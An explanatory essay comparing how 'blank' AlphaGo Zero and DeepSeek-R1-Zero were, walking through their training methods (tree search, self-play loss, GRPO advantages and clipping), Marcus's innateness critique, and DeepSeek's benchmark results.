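# How tabula rasa was DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

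## What do "zero" and "tabula rasa" mean for these two systems?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Given a problem in mathematics, programming or science, it writes out long working before its answer. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct final answers and skipped the usual earlier step, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The "Zero" refers to that omission. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

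DeepSeek-R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, announced in October 2017. Earlier AlphaGo programs first learned from thousands of games between human players, and one beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started from random moves, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten Lee. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described this as learning "tabula rasa", a Latin phrase usually translated as "blank slate".

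DeepMind removed the human games, so the network started with nothing learned from human play. DeepSeek removed one stage of training but kept the stage before it, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, most of it written by people. Whether "zero" describes both systems depends on what counts as prior knowledge.

### How such systems learn

Both systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many simple sums. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that each connection in the network has a number called a weight, and each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and squashes the total into a fixed range. The network learns by a formula that changes the weights to bring the output closer to a desired one. A network with random weights behaves randomly, and whatever it learns later is stored in the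 weights, so the starting weights are the obvious place to look for knowledge that a system had before training.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, engineers run an enormous collection of text through the network and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text in the style of that collection. It may well follow a question with more questions, because no one has yet trained it to answer. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights.

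Suppose the question is 17 × 24. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies a complete answer, such as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, the sum is 408." Training raises the probability of every token in that answer, including the working. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without being given a worked answer. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more probable. The learner's policy is its way of choosing its next action. For a language model, the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself.

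An outcome reward depends only on the result. A program checks whether the last line is 408 and does not score the chain of thought, the text before it. (DeepSeek did add a reward for separating the working from the answer.) If an attempt that reaches 408 includes an unnecessary check or a few words of Chinese, training can make those more likely too.

AlphaGo Zero's outcome reward was the result of a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It trained through self-play, with the same network guiding the moves of both sides, so its opponent was always equally strong. The rules of Go determined the winner. R1-Zero had no opponent and needed questions from outside, each with a known answer or a set of tests.

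### From white paper to random weights

A *tabula rasa* was a wax tablet smoothed to remove its writing. Duschinsky (2012), in *Tabula Rasa and Human Nature*, traces the image to Aristotle, who compared the mind to a writing tablet with nothing yet on it, and the phrase to the Latin translation that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus used. Most people now connect the phrase with John Locke. In his 1690 *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke asked readers to suppose the mind "white paper, void of all characters", and said that its materials come from experience. He had written "rasa tabula" in his drafts but dropped it from the published book. Duschinsky attributes the phrase's association with Locke to Leibniz, who disagreed with him.

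Locke also didn't think the mind starts out completely blank. He denied that people are born with ideas, but he assumed they are born with abilities such as comparing and abstracting ideas, which he called "powers intrinsical". Duschinsky argues that later writers mostly used "tabula rasa" for an extreme view they wanted to reject. Computer scientists are unusual in using the phrase to describe their own work.

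Turing (1950) had already applied the idea of a blank slate to machines. He proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He had tried teaching a simple machine by reward and punishment, without much success. This was hard, he explained, because a pupil taught only this way receives, roughly, no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a language, to convey the rest.

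Turing's estimate can be applied to R1-Zero. Its reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. If each grade is a yes or no on correctness and another on format, the rewards total little more than a megabyte. Turing's bound is rough, and a little feedback in the right place can change behaviour a great deal. Still, a megabyte of grades is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from nothing.

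In the first experiments with TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, the network began with random weights and received only the number of checkers at each location on the board. Tesauro called this "zero knowledge built in" in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*. After 200,000 games against itself, the best of these networks played about as well as his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added hand-made features that measured things good players attend to, and later versions came close to the best players in the world. He still thought it "liberating" to do without human teachers, since the program would not copy their mistakes.

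DeepMind made the same argument for Go in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017), which presented a method that needs no human data and no "domain knowledge beyond game rules". In practice, tabula rasa meant that the weights started out random, every training game came from self-play, and the input was only the arrangement of stones, now and over the preceding moves. Silver and colleagues wrote that expert data is expensive or unreliable, and that even good data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it. They checked this by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, so imitation produced the weaker player, at least for that network and that collection of games.

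### How blank is blank?

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the phrase. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to treat the cognition of any agent, animal or machine, as a function of four things:

*cognition = f(a, r, k, e)*

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in formats of representation (a board as a grid, a text as a row of tokens), *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would start with *r* and *k* at zero and almost no *a* (perhaps a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward), and would get everything else from experience.

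No working system can be completely blank. Marcus cites David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. A learner has to generalise from its experience in some way, and its algorithm determines that way in advance, so *a* cannot be zero. He cites work by Stuart Geman and colleagues for a similar point about *r*. Blankness therefore comes in degrees, and Marcus judged AlphaGo Zero to be far from completely blank, mainly because its programmers had built in a procedure for searching through possible moves.

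The formula is harder to apply to R1-Zero, because whether the model counts as nearly blank depends on which starting point we choose. If we start at pretraining, *k* is close to zero, and *e* includes trillions of tokens as well as the reinforcement learning. Locke might have been satisfied with that, since everything the model knows would then come from experience. If we start at reinforcement learning, *k* includes everything the base model had already learned.

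Another problem with *e* is that it combines what a system learns by trial and error with what it absorbs from other people's writing. That is the distinction that matters for judging whether a machine has reasoned its way out of human habits. The useful concept here is the human prior, which is anything a system has from people before its own trial and error begins, including text, concepts, rules, formats, problem sets and built-in algorithms. By this definition, R1-Zero's pretraining text is a human prior whether we count the system as starting before or after pretraining.

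"How blank?" then turns into several questions, and the two systems do not get the same answers.

| Blank of what? | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | No human games | No worked solutions after pretraining |
| Rules | The rules of Go, built in | No rules of reasoning, but a program to check answers |
| Structure | A network plus a built-in search | A network, and a template asking for reasoning before the answer |
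| Tasks | One game, with endless new positions from self-play | Questions from outside, with answers or tests |
| Starting weights | Random | Those of DeepSeek-V3-Base |

The two meanings of "zero" are most alike in the first row, but only if we ignore the worked solutions in R1-Zero's pretraining text. They differ most in the last row. In structure, R1-Zero is arguably the blanker system, because it had no search procedure wrapped around the network.

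### What DeepSeek claimed

Guo and colleagues gave a reason for skipping SFT that closely resembles DeepMind's argument about a ceiling. They argue that a model that learns to reproduce human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and cannot explore better routes that no person would take. They add that the solutions people write down often leave out reflection and checking. A textbook proof, for instance, seldom shows the wrong turns that came before the route that worked, so a model that imitates such proofs gets little practice in noticing mistakes. They say R1-Zero explores patterns of reasoning by itself, "independent of human priors". The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, uses the same words.

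DeepSeek's own results don't show whether human examples cap a model's performance. The company's next model, DeepSeek-R1, started with SFT on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, followed by reinforcement learning. It finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, 79.8% to 77.9%, and well ahead on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 65.9% to 50.0%. Those scores suggest that the examples did not impose a cap, but R1-Zero did better on the Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%. The training of the two models also differed in too many other ways for these scores to settle the question. For example, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy in the company's own tests.

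"Independent of human priors" could mean only that no human demonstrations guided the model during reinforcement learning. This is true, because DeepSeek designed the training that way. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, wrote that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck", by which it chiefly meant the experts who label reasoning steps. "Independent of human priors" could also make a much stronger claim, that the reasoning patterns themselves do not derive from humans at all.

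The appendix that contains the phrase also gives a reason to doubt the bolder reading. Guo and colleagues write there that the base model's pretraining text included a significant volume of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. If they are right, R1-Zero began its exploration from patterns that people had already written down, and the question to test is how far training took it away from them.

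## How blank was AlphaGo Zero?

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and no human games, but its programmers gave it the rules of Go and a procedure for looking ahead. How much these matter depends on what they do during training.

### The training loop

The network takes in the board as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones over the last eight positions, eight do the same for the opponent, and one gives the colour to play. The history is included because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. The network computes two outputs from these grids, both meaningless when its weights are random. The first, *p*, gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board, plus passing). The second, *v*, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the current player will win.

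Before every move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations. The search grows a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. In one simulation, the program walks down the tree, and at each position *s* it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q(s, a) + m · P(s, a) · √(ΣN(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))*

*N(s, a)* counts how often earlier simulations took that move, and *ΣN(s, b)* is the total for all moves from that position. *Q* is the average of the *v* estimates for positions reached after the move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *m* is a constant that sets how much to explore. A move with a high *P* gets simulations early, but its bonus shrinks as its visits add up, and it then needs a good *Q* to get more. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs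 the network to get *p* and *v* there, and updates the averages for the moves that led to it. If the game has ended at that position, the program uses the rules to score it.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of the visits became its new probability in a set called π. Silver and colleagues report that π usually picks much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, *p*, because the search looks ahead from the moves the network suggests. To keep training games varied, the program chose each of the first 30 moves with probability proportional to its visits. After that, it played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, so that the search might try any legal move.

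When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, *z*: +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others. Because both sides are equally weak, these results are informative from the first game. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

*l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c||θ||²*

The term *(z − v)²* is the squared error of the forecast. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player to move won, the squared error is 0.64.

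The term *−π·log p* measures how badly the network's move probabilities match the search's. Suppose there are only three moves, and the search gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the network gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The term is then about 1.39. It falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

The term *c||θ||²* is the sum of the squared weights times a constant, *c* = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising quirks of particular games.

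The updated network guides later searches, which give it better moves to copy. As a safeguard, after every 1,000 updates DeepMind had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games.

The winner of each game is the only outside signal in this loop. At one bit per game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run supplied about 0.6 megabytes of information, less than R1-Zero received in rewards. AlphaGo Zero still learned Go starting from random play, although Turing's argument about reward and punishment would suggest that a pupil can't learn much from so little information.

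It could do so because every position also came with π, a comparison of the available moves after 1,600 simulations. The search works out consequences of the rules without adding information about the world, and in Go the rules determine which moves are good. So the rules and the search, both supplied by people, together did what Turing had wanted a second channel to do.

### Results, and a comparison with human teaching

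The three-day run updated the weights 700,000 times, using 2,048 positions each time. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as the match in Seoul, running on four of Google's TPU chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

DeepMind then trained a network about twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same network design and training algorithm but started from human games, so the result fits the idea that human examples hold a program back. The result doesn't prove this, because Master also kept hand-made input features and rollouts, which are fast games that a program plays out to the end to judge a position.

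DeepMind trained its control network to imitate human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. On professional games, the network gave its highest probability to the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days. But it played worse, and it was worse at predicting who would win those professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.207 against 0.177. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses the error comparison, apparently by mistake.) Copying amateurs is a weak form of human teaching, so this comparison can't show what the best possible human data would do.

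A network that had never seen a human game matched professionals on 49.0% of their moves, often with hundreds of options to choose from. Many of these shared moves are simply good ones, which the network found without learning them from people. Similarly, a resemblance between R1-Zero's reasoning and a person's is not enough to show that the reasoning came from human text.

### What it found, and in what order

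After three hours of training, the program mostly tried to capture stones greedily, much like a beginner. By 19 hours, its games involved territory, influence and the life and death of groups. A game from hour 70 included several battles and a complicated fight over a repeating position, and was won by half a point.

Silver and colleagues show five familiar joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, that appeared during AlphaGo Zero's training. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the "3-3 invasion", which is also common in professional play. Later it moved to a variation that people had not known. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, discovered through self-play all 12 of the chess openings that people play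 most.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, although human beginners learn them early. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at each step, and the outcome can depend on a single stone far away. Facebook AI (2019) explains that ladders rely on anticipation more than many other sequences do, and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. People find this easy because the pattern repeats, so once they see it, they can just follow the diagonal. A tree search has no such shortcut and must build the sequence move by move, among all the alternatives.

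Later programs also had trouble with ladders. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ladder mistakes still occur with thousands of simulations per move. A superhuman player taught by humans would be unlikely to have this gap, so it is fairly good evidence that the program taught itself.

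### What people built in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that the system used, meaning whatever someone would have to replace before it could learn a different game of this kind:

- **Rules.** During search, the program used the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves and to tell when a game was over.
- **Scoring.** It counted points by the Tromp-Taylor rules, because the usual human methods can leave the score unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders.
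- **The grid.** The input has the shape of the board, and the network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small filters at every point. A pattern that it learns in one corner carries over to the others.
- **Symmetry.** A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. Training used all eight versions of each position, and the search turned or flipped positions at random before evaluating them.

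Tree search is not on the list, presumably because it would work for another game without change. But people invented it, and DeepMind tuned its settings for Go automatically. All earlier programs had included the advice never to fill in your own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but DeepMind left it out of AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero played far better with the search than without it. Elo ratings measure strength from the results of games, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of the time. With five seconds per move, the version trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185. When DeepMind turned the search off and played the network's most probable move, the rating was 3,055. The gap of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

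A rating of 3,055 is still remarkable for a player that never looks ahead. It is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015. But AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, so without search even the 40-day network would have lost almost every game to it. With search, the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Much of the network's own skill also came from search, because it learned by copying the search's choices.

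### Marcus's objection

Marcus argued that the program was not "tabula rasa" because it had parts like these, which it had not learned for itself. He added that the programmers were not naive about Go. One of the paper's authors was Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo Fan had beaten, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, and found the older system blanker in four ways. It was not given the rules. It had no representation designed for a particular game, only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. It had no game-specific way to multiply its data, such as rotating the Go board. It also had no tree search, which Marcus considered the most important difference.

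Marcus suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and kept quiet about it. His main inference depends only on the assumption that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unmodified, which is plausible. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its extra structure, and illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff". He predicted that one system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either existing system.

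He also thought the built-in parts tied the program to one task. A person, by contrast, can play on a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning Go. The board-size problem turned out to be simple to solve. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a program called KataGo from random play, and its single network learned to play on boards of several sizes and under several sets of rules.

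### Taking the priors away

One way to test Marcus's argument is to remove the built-in parts and see what happens. DeepMind had already begun to do this with AlphaZero, which it described a few weeks before Marcus wrote. He noted that AlphaZero did without the symmetries in chess, where they don't hold, but it also did without them in Go. In the version of the paper that *Science* published in December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

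The symmetries probably reduced the number of training games AlphaGo Zero needed. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, more than four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days, and beat it 60–40 in a match. The two programs also differed in other ways, including the number of simulations per move, so the extra games don't cleanly measure how much the symmetries helped.

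AlphaZero also used the same network design for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), although convolution suits them less well than Go. A queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn's moves depend on where it stands. People still had to describe each game to the program. The chess input had 119 grids, including some for castling rights and repeated positions, compared with 17 for Go.

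MuZero removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

1. A representation function turns the observed board into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
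3. A prediction function computes *p* and *v* from a hidden state.

Training only requires MuZero's hidden states to produce accurate predictions of moves, results and rewards, so they do not have to resemble a board. The search runs on this learned substitute for the game. It can consider illegal moves, but the network soon gives them low probabilities because they never occur in the training games. MuZero still received the list of legal moves for the actual position, and the rules of the real game determined who had won.

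MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games, so one algorithm covered both cases that Marcus had compared. This took more machinery, as he predicted, in the sense that MuZero learned a model of its game and neither earlier system had one. In the terms of his formula, built-in knowledge (*k*) went down and built-in algorithms (*a*) went up. Some human knowledge also came in through the input. For chess, DeepMind gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that only someone who knew the rules would make.

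| Did people supply it for Go? | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | No | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves | Yes | Yes | Only for the actual position |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marcus's objection holds up best for the last two rows, because DeepMind kept both parts throughout. Even in Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained MuZero played slightly better across the 57 games when it searched more, up to about 100 simulations per move. They tried training without search on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, by replacing MuZero's training method with the Q-learning used in earlier Atari systems. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

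Wu's experiments measured how much Go-specific knowledge speeds up training. KataGo's input included facts that a human player would point out, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. When Wu removed these features and two small shortcuts for the end of the game, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. This factor comes from runs of about two days and might differ in longer ones. The effect is modest compared with KataGo's overall gain in efficiency. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, and most of the saving came from improvements other than these features.

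### The sense in which the phrase was earned

Taken literally, "tabula rasa" and "without human knowledge", the phrase in the title of DeepMind's paper, were both wrong. The *Science* article defines "tabula rasa" more narrowly as learning "without domain-specific human knowledge or data", and cites one algorithm's success in several games as evidence. Even that definition slightly overstates how blank AlphaGo Zero was, because it had the rules and symmetries of Go.

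AlphaGo Zero did lack human advice about how to play well. People told it what counts as a legal move and a win, and gave it a general way to look ahead, but no openings, examples of good shape or method for judging who was winning. People had also found this kind of advice the hardest part of Go to put into a program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that no scientist had found successful heuristics for the game.

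DeepMind's phrase "tabula rasa" is therefore accurate for strategy. AlphaGo Zero's weights started as random numbers, and all of its skill at choosing moves came from applying the search and the rules to its own games.

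## How was R1-Zero trained, and where did people shape it?

AlphaGo Zero learned which moves were good by searching ahead before each one, but R1-Zero had no search. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. During this stage, nobody showed the model how to solve a problem. But people chose the problems, supplied the correct answers, and set the layout of each reply and the formula for updating the model's weights from the scores.

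### One training step

At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. The sampling temperature was 1, so the model picked each token with exactly the probability its network assigned, and the 16 answers to one question could differ a great deal. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, roughly the length of a short novel.

A program then scored the answers by fixed rules. For a mathematics question, it looked for the final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box, and gave 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it ran the model's code on test cases. The program also checked that the model's working was between opening and closing thinking tags. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the total reward as the sum of these accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally.

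To save time, DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 answers at once, split them at random into 16 batches, and updated the weights once per batch. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model generated the answers, and the update formula had to allow for this.

### From scores to new weights

The formula belongs to an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024 for an earlier mathematical model. GRPO first works out how good each score is for that question. A correct answer to a hard question deserves more credit than a correct answer to an easy one, so GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

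*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)*

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of answer *i*, *Aᵢ* is that answer's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives:

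| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

When all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

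The top row shows that R1-Zero depended on its pretraining. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never produces a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. The base model started at 15.6% on AIME. On a question it solves 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer, compared with fewer than 2% on a question it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

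A language model with random weights would do far worse than that. It would choose among more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position, so its chance of writing even five particular tokens in a row would be below 1 in 10²⁵. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game of random moves, because one side always won, but R1-Zero had to start from a model that was already fairly good at mathematics.

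GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer also gets +1.73. Over millions of answers, much of this undeserved credit should cancel out, because a useless habit turns up about as often in wrong answers as in right ones. Still, a single number for an entire chain of thought is a much coarser training signal than AlphaGo Zero got from its search at every move.

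### Why there is no value estimate

A more common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network called a value model. It estimates the reward that a partly written answer will get once finished, much as AlphaGo Zero's *v* estimates who will win from a given position. PPO can then credit a token for raising that estimate.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek explains why it didn't use a value model. A value model is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, which adds a lot of computation at 671 billion weights. It also has to predict from part of an answer how the whole will turn out. This is hard when answers are long, because the model being trained may later correct or contradict what it wrote at the start.

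DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a smaller model, using MATH, a collection of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. This suggests that the choice of GRPO mattered more for the resources needed for training than for what a model can learn. The choice may also have affected the length of answers. DeepSeek notes that the usual form of PPO adds a small penalty at each token for departing from a reference model, which can discourage long answers. GRPO applies that penalty differently.

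### The clipped objective

GRPO puts the advantages into an objective, a quantity that each update tries to increase:

*J = average over i of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D ]*

The ratio *ρᵢ* is the probability of answer *i* under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. It starts at 1 and moves away from that value as the weights are updated. Without clipping, training could increase *J* by making one successful answer far more probable based on a single group of 16 answers.

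The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. DeepSeek does not give the value of *ε* for R1-Zero, so this example uses 0.2. Once a correct answer is 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote it, making it more probable no longer increases the first part of the formula. For a wrong answer, the gain stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times what it was. If a wrong answer has become more probable, the *min* keeps the unclipped value, so the model still gets the full correction.

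The last part, *β · D*, penalises distance from a reference model. *D* estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

*D = P_ref / P_new − log(P_ref / P_new) − 1*

*P_ref* and *P_new* are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model assign to the same text. *D* is zero when they are equal. If the current model assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, *D* is about 0.19. DeepSeek set *β* to 0.001, so the penalty for that token is about 0.0002, tiny compared with advantages of around 1.

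The reference was DeepSeek-V3-Base for only the first 400 steps. DeepSeek then replaced it every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training, for a total of 25 replacements before the run ended. It did so because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and DeepSeek wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping the training stable. The penalty therefore slowed the model's departure from DeepSeek-V3-Base but didn't limit how far it could go.

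Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of training needs no KL penalty. Developers usually add one when the rewards come from another neural network trained on human preferences. That network is reliable only for text that resembles its training examples, so it helps to keep the model from straying far from such text. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is equally reliable on unfamiliar text.

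### A formula that may favour long answers

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and reflective words such as "wait" became more common. DeepSeek took the longer answers as a sign that the model had learned to think for longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that part of the increase in length came from the training formula.

The analysed version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.00058 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore penalises each token less in a longer wrong answer, which can gradually make the model's wrong answers longer.

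Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Answers became longer as rewards rose, with or without the division by length, but with it they kept getting longer after rewards began rising more slowly. The researchers then removed both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, which made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy.

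They stopped dividing by the standard deviation because doing so gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division doubles the raw differences when 8 of 16 answers are correct, but roughly quadruples them when only one is.

It is unclear how far the length effect applies to R1-Zero, because the formula DeepSeek published for R1-Zero doesn't divide by length, and results from a model with 1.5 billion weights may not carry over to one with 671 billion. Still, the experiment is a reason not to read every extra thousand tokens as extra reasoning.

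### The scale of the run

DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which took about 198 hours, or a little over eight days. The total is about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour.

Pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip, some 26 times as much as this run, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's charts that R1-Zero's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the run's 5.3 million answers total about 21 billion tokens, roughly one for every 700 of the 14.8 trillion in pretraining. The true total is probably somewhat higher because answers were longer near the end.

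At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. In the January 2025 version of its paper, DeepSeek had written that the growth in thinking time was "not the result of external adjustments". That fairly describes the gradual growth before step 8,200, apart from any effect of the formula, but not the jump, which followed DeepSeek's change to the limit.

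### The scores

The AIME 2024 set has 30 problems, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% means the model went from solving between four and five problems per attempt, on average, to about 23. DeepSeek also scored the model by majority vote, counting only its most common answer to each problem across many attempts. This gave 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems.

The improvement was greatest on hard problems. MATH has five difficulty levels, and R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90% over the run.

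The base model may have seen solutions to the 2024 AIME, because the contest took place in the first weeks of that year and solutions were online by July 2024, when the pretraining text ends. DeepSeek removed any pretraining text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. It took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning from competitions before 2023. R1-Zero's 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese olympiad is reassuring, because that contest took place after the July cutoff.

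### Why the first version gave 71.0%

When DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, its paper gave the final AIME score as 71.0%. The later version gives 77.9%, and DeepSeek doesn't explain the change.

The January figure most likely came from an earlier point in the run. Epoch AI estimated from the January charts that they covered about 8,000 training steps. If that is right, DeepSeek measured 71.0% shortly before it doubled the length limit, and the later gain of 6.9 points came from longer answers and about 2,400 more steps.

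However, *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of reading notes on a personal blog, puts the end of the January curve at 8,500 steps, which would be after the change. Both numbers were read off a chart, and I don't expect them to be accurate to within a few hundred steps.

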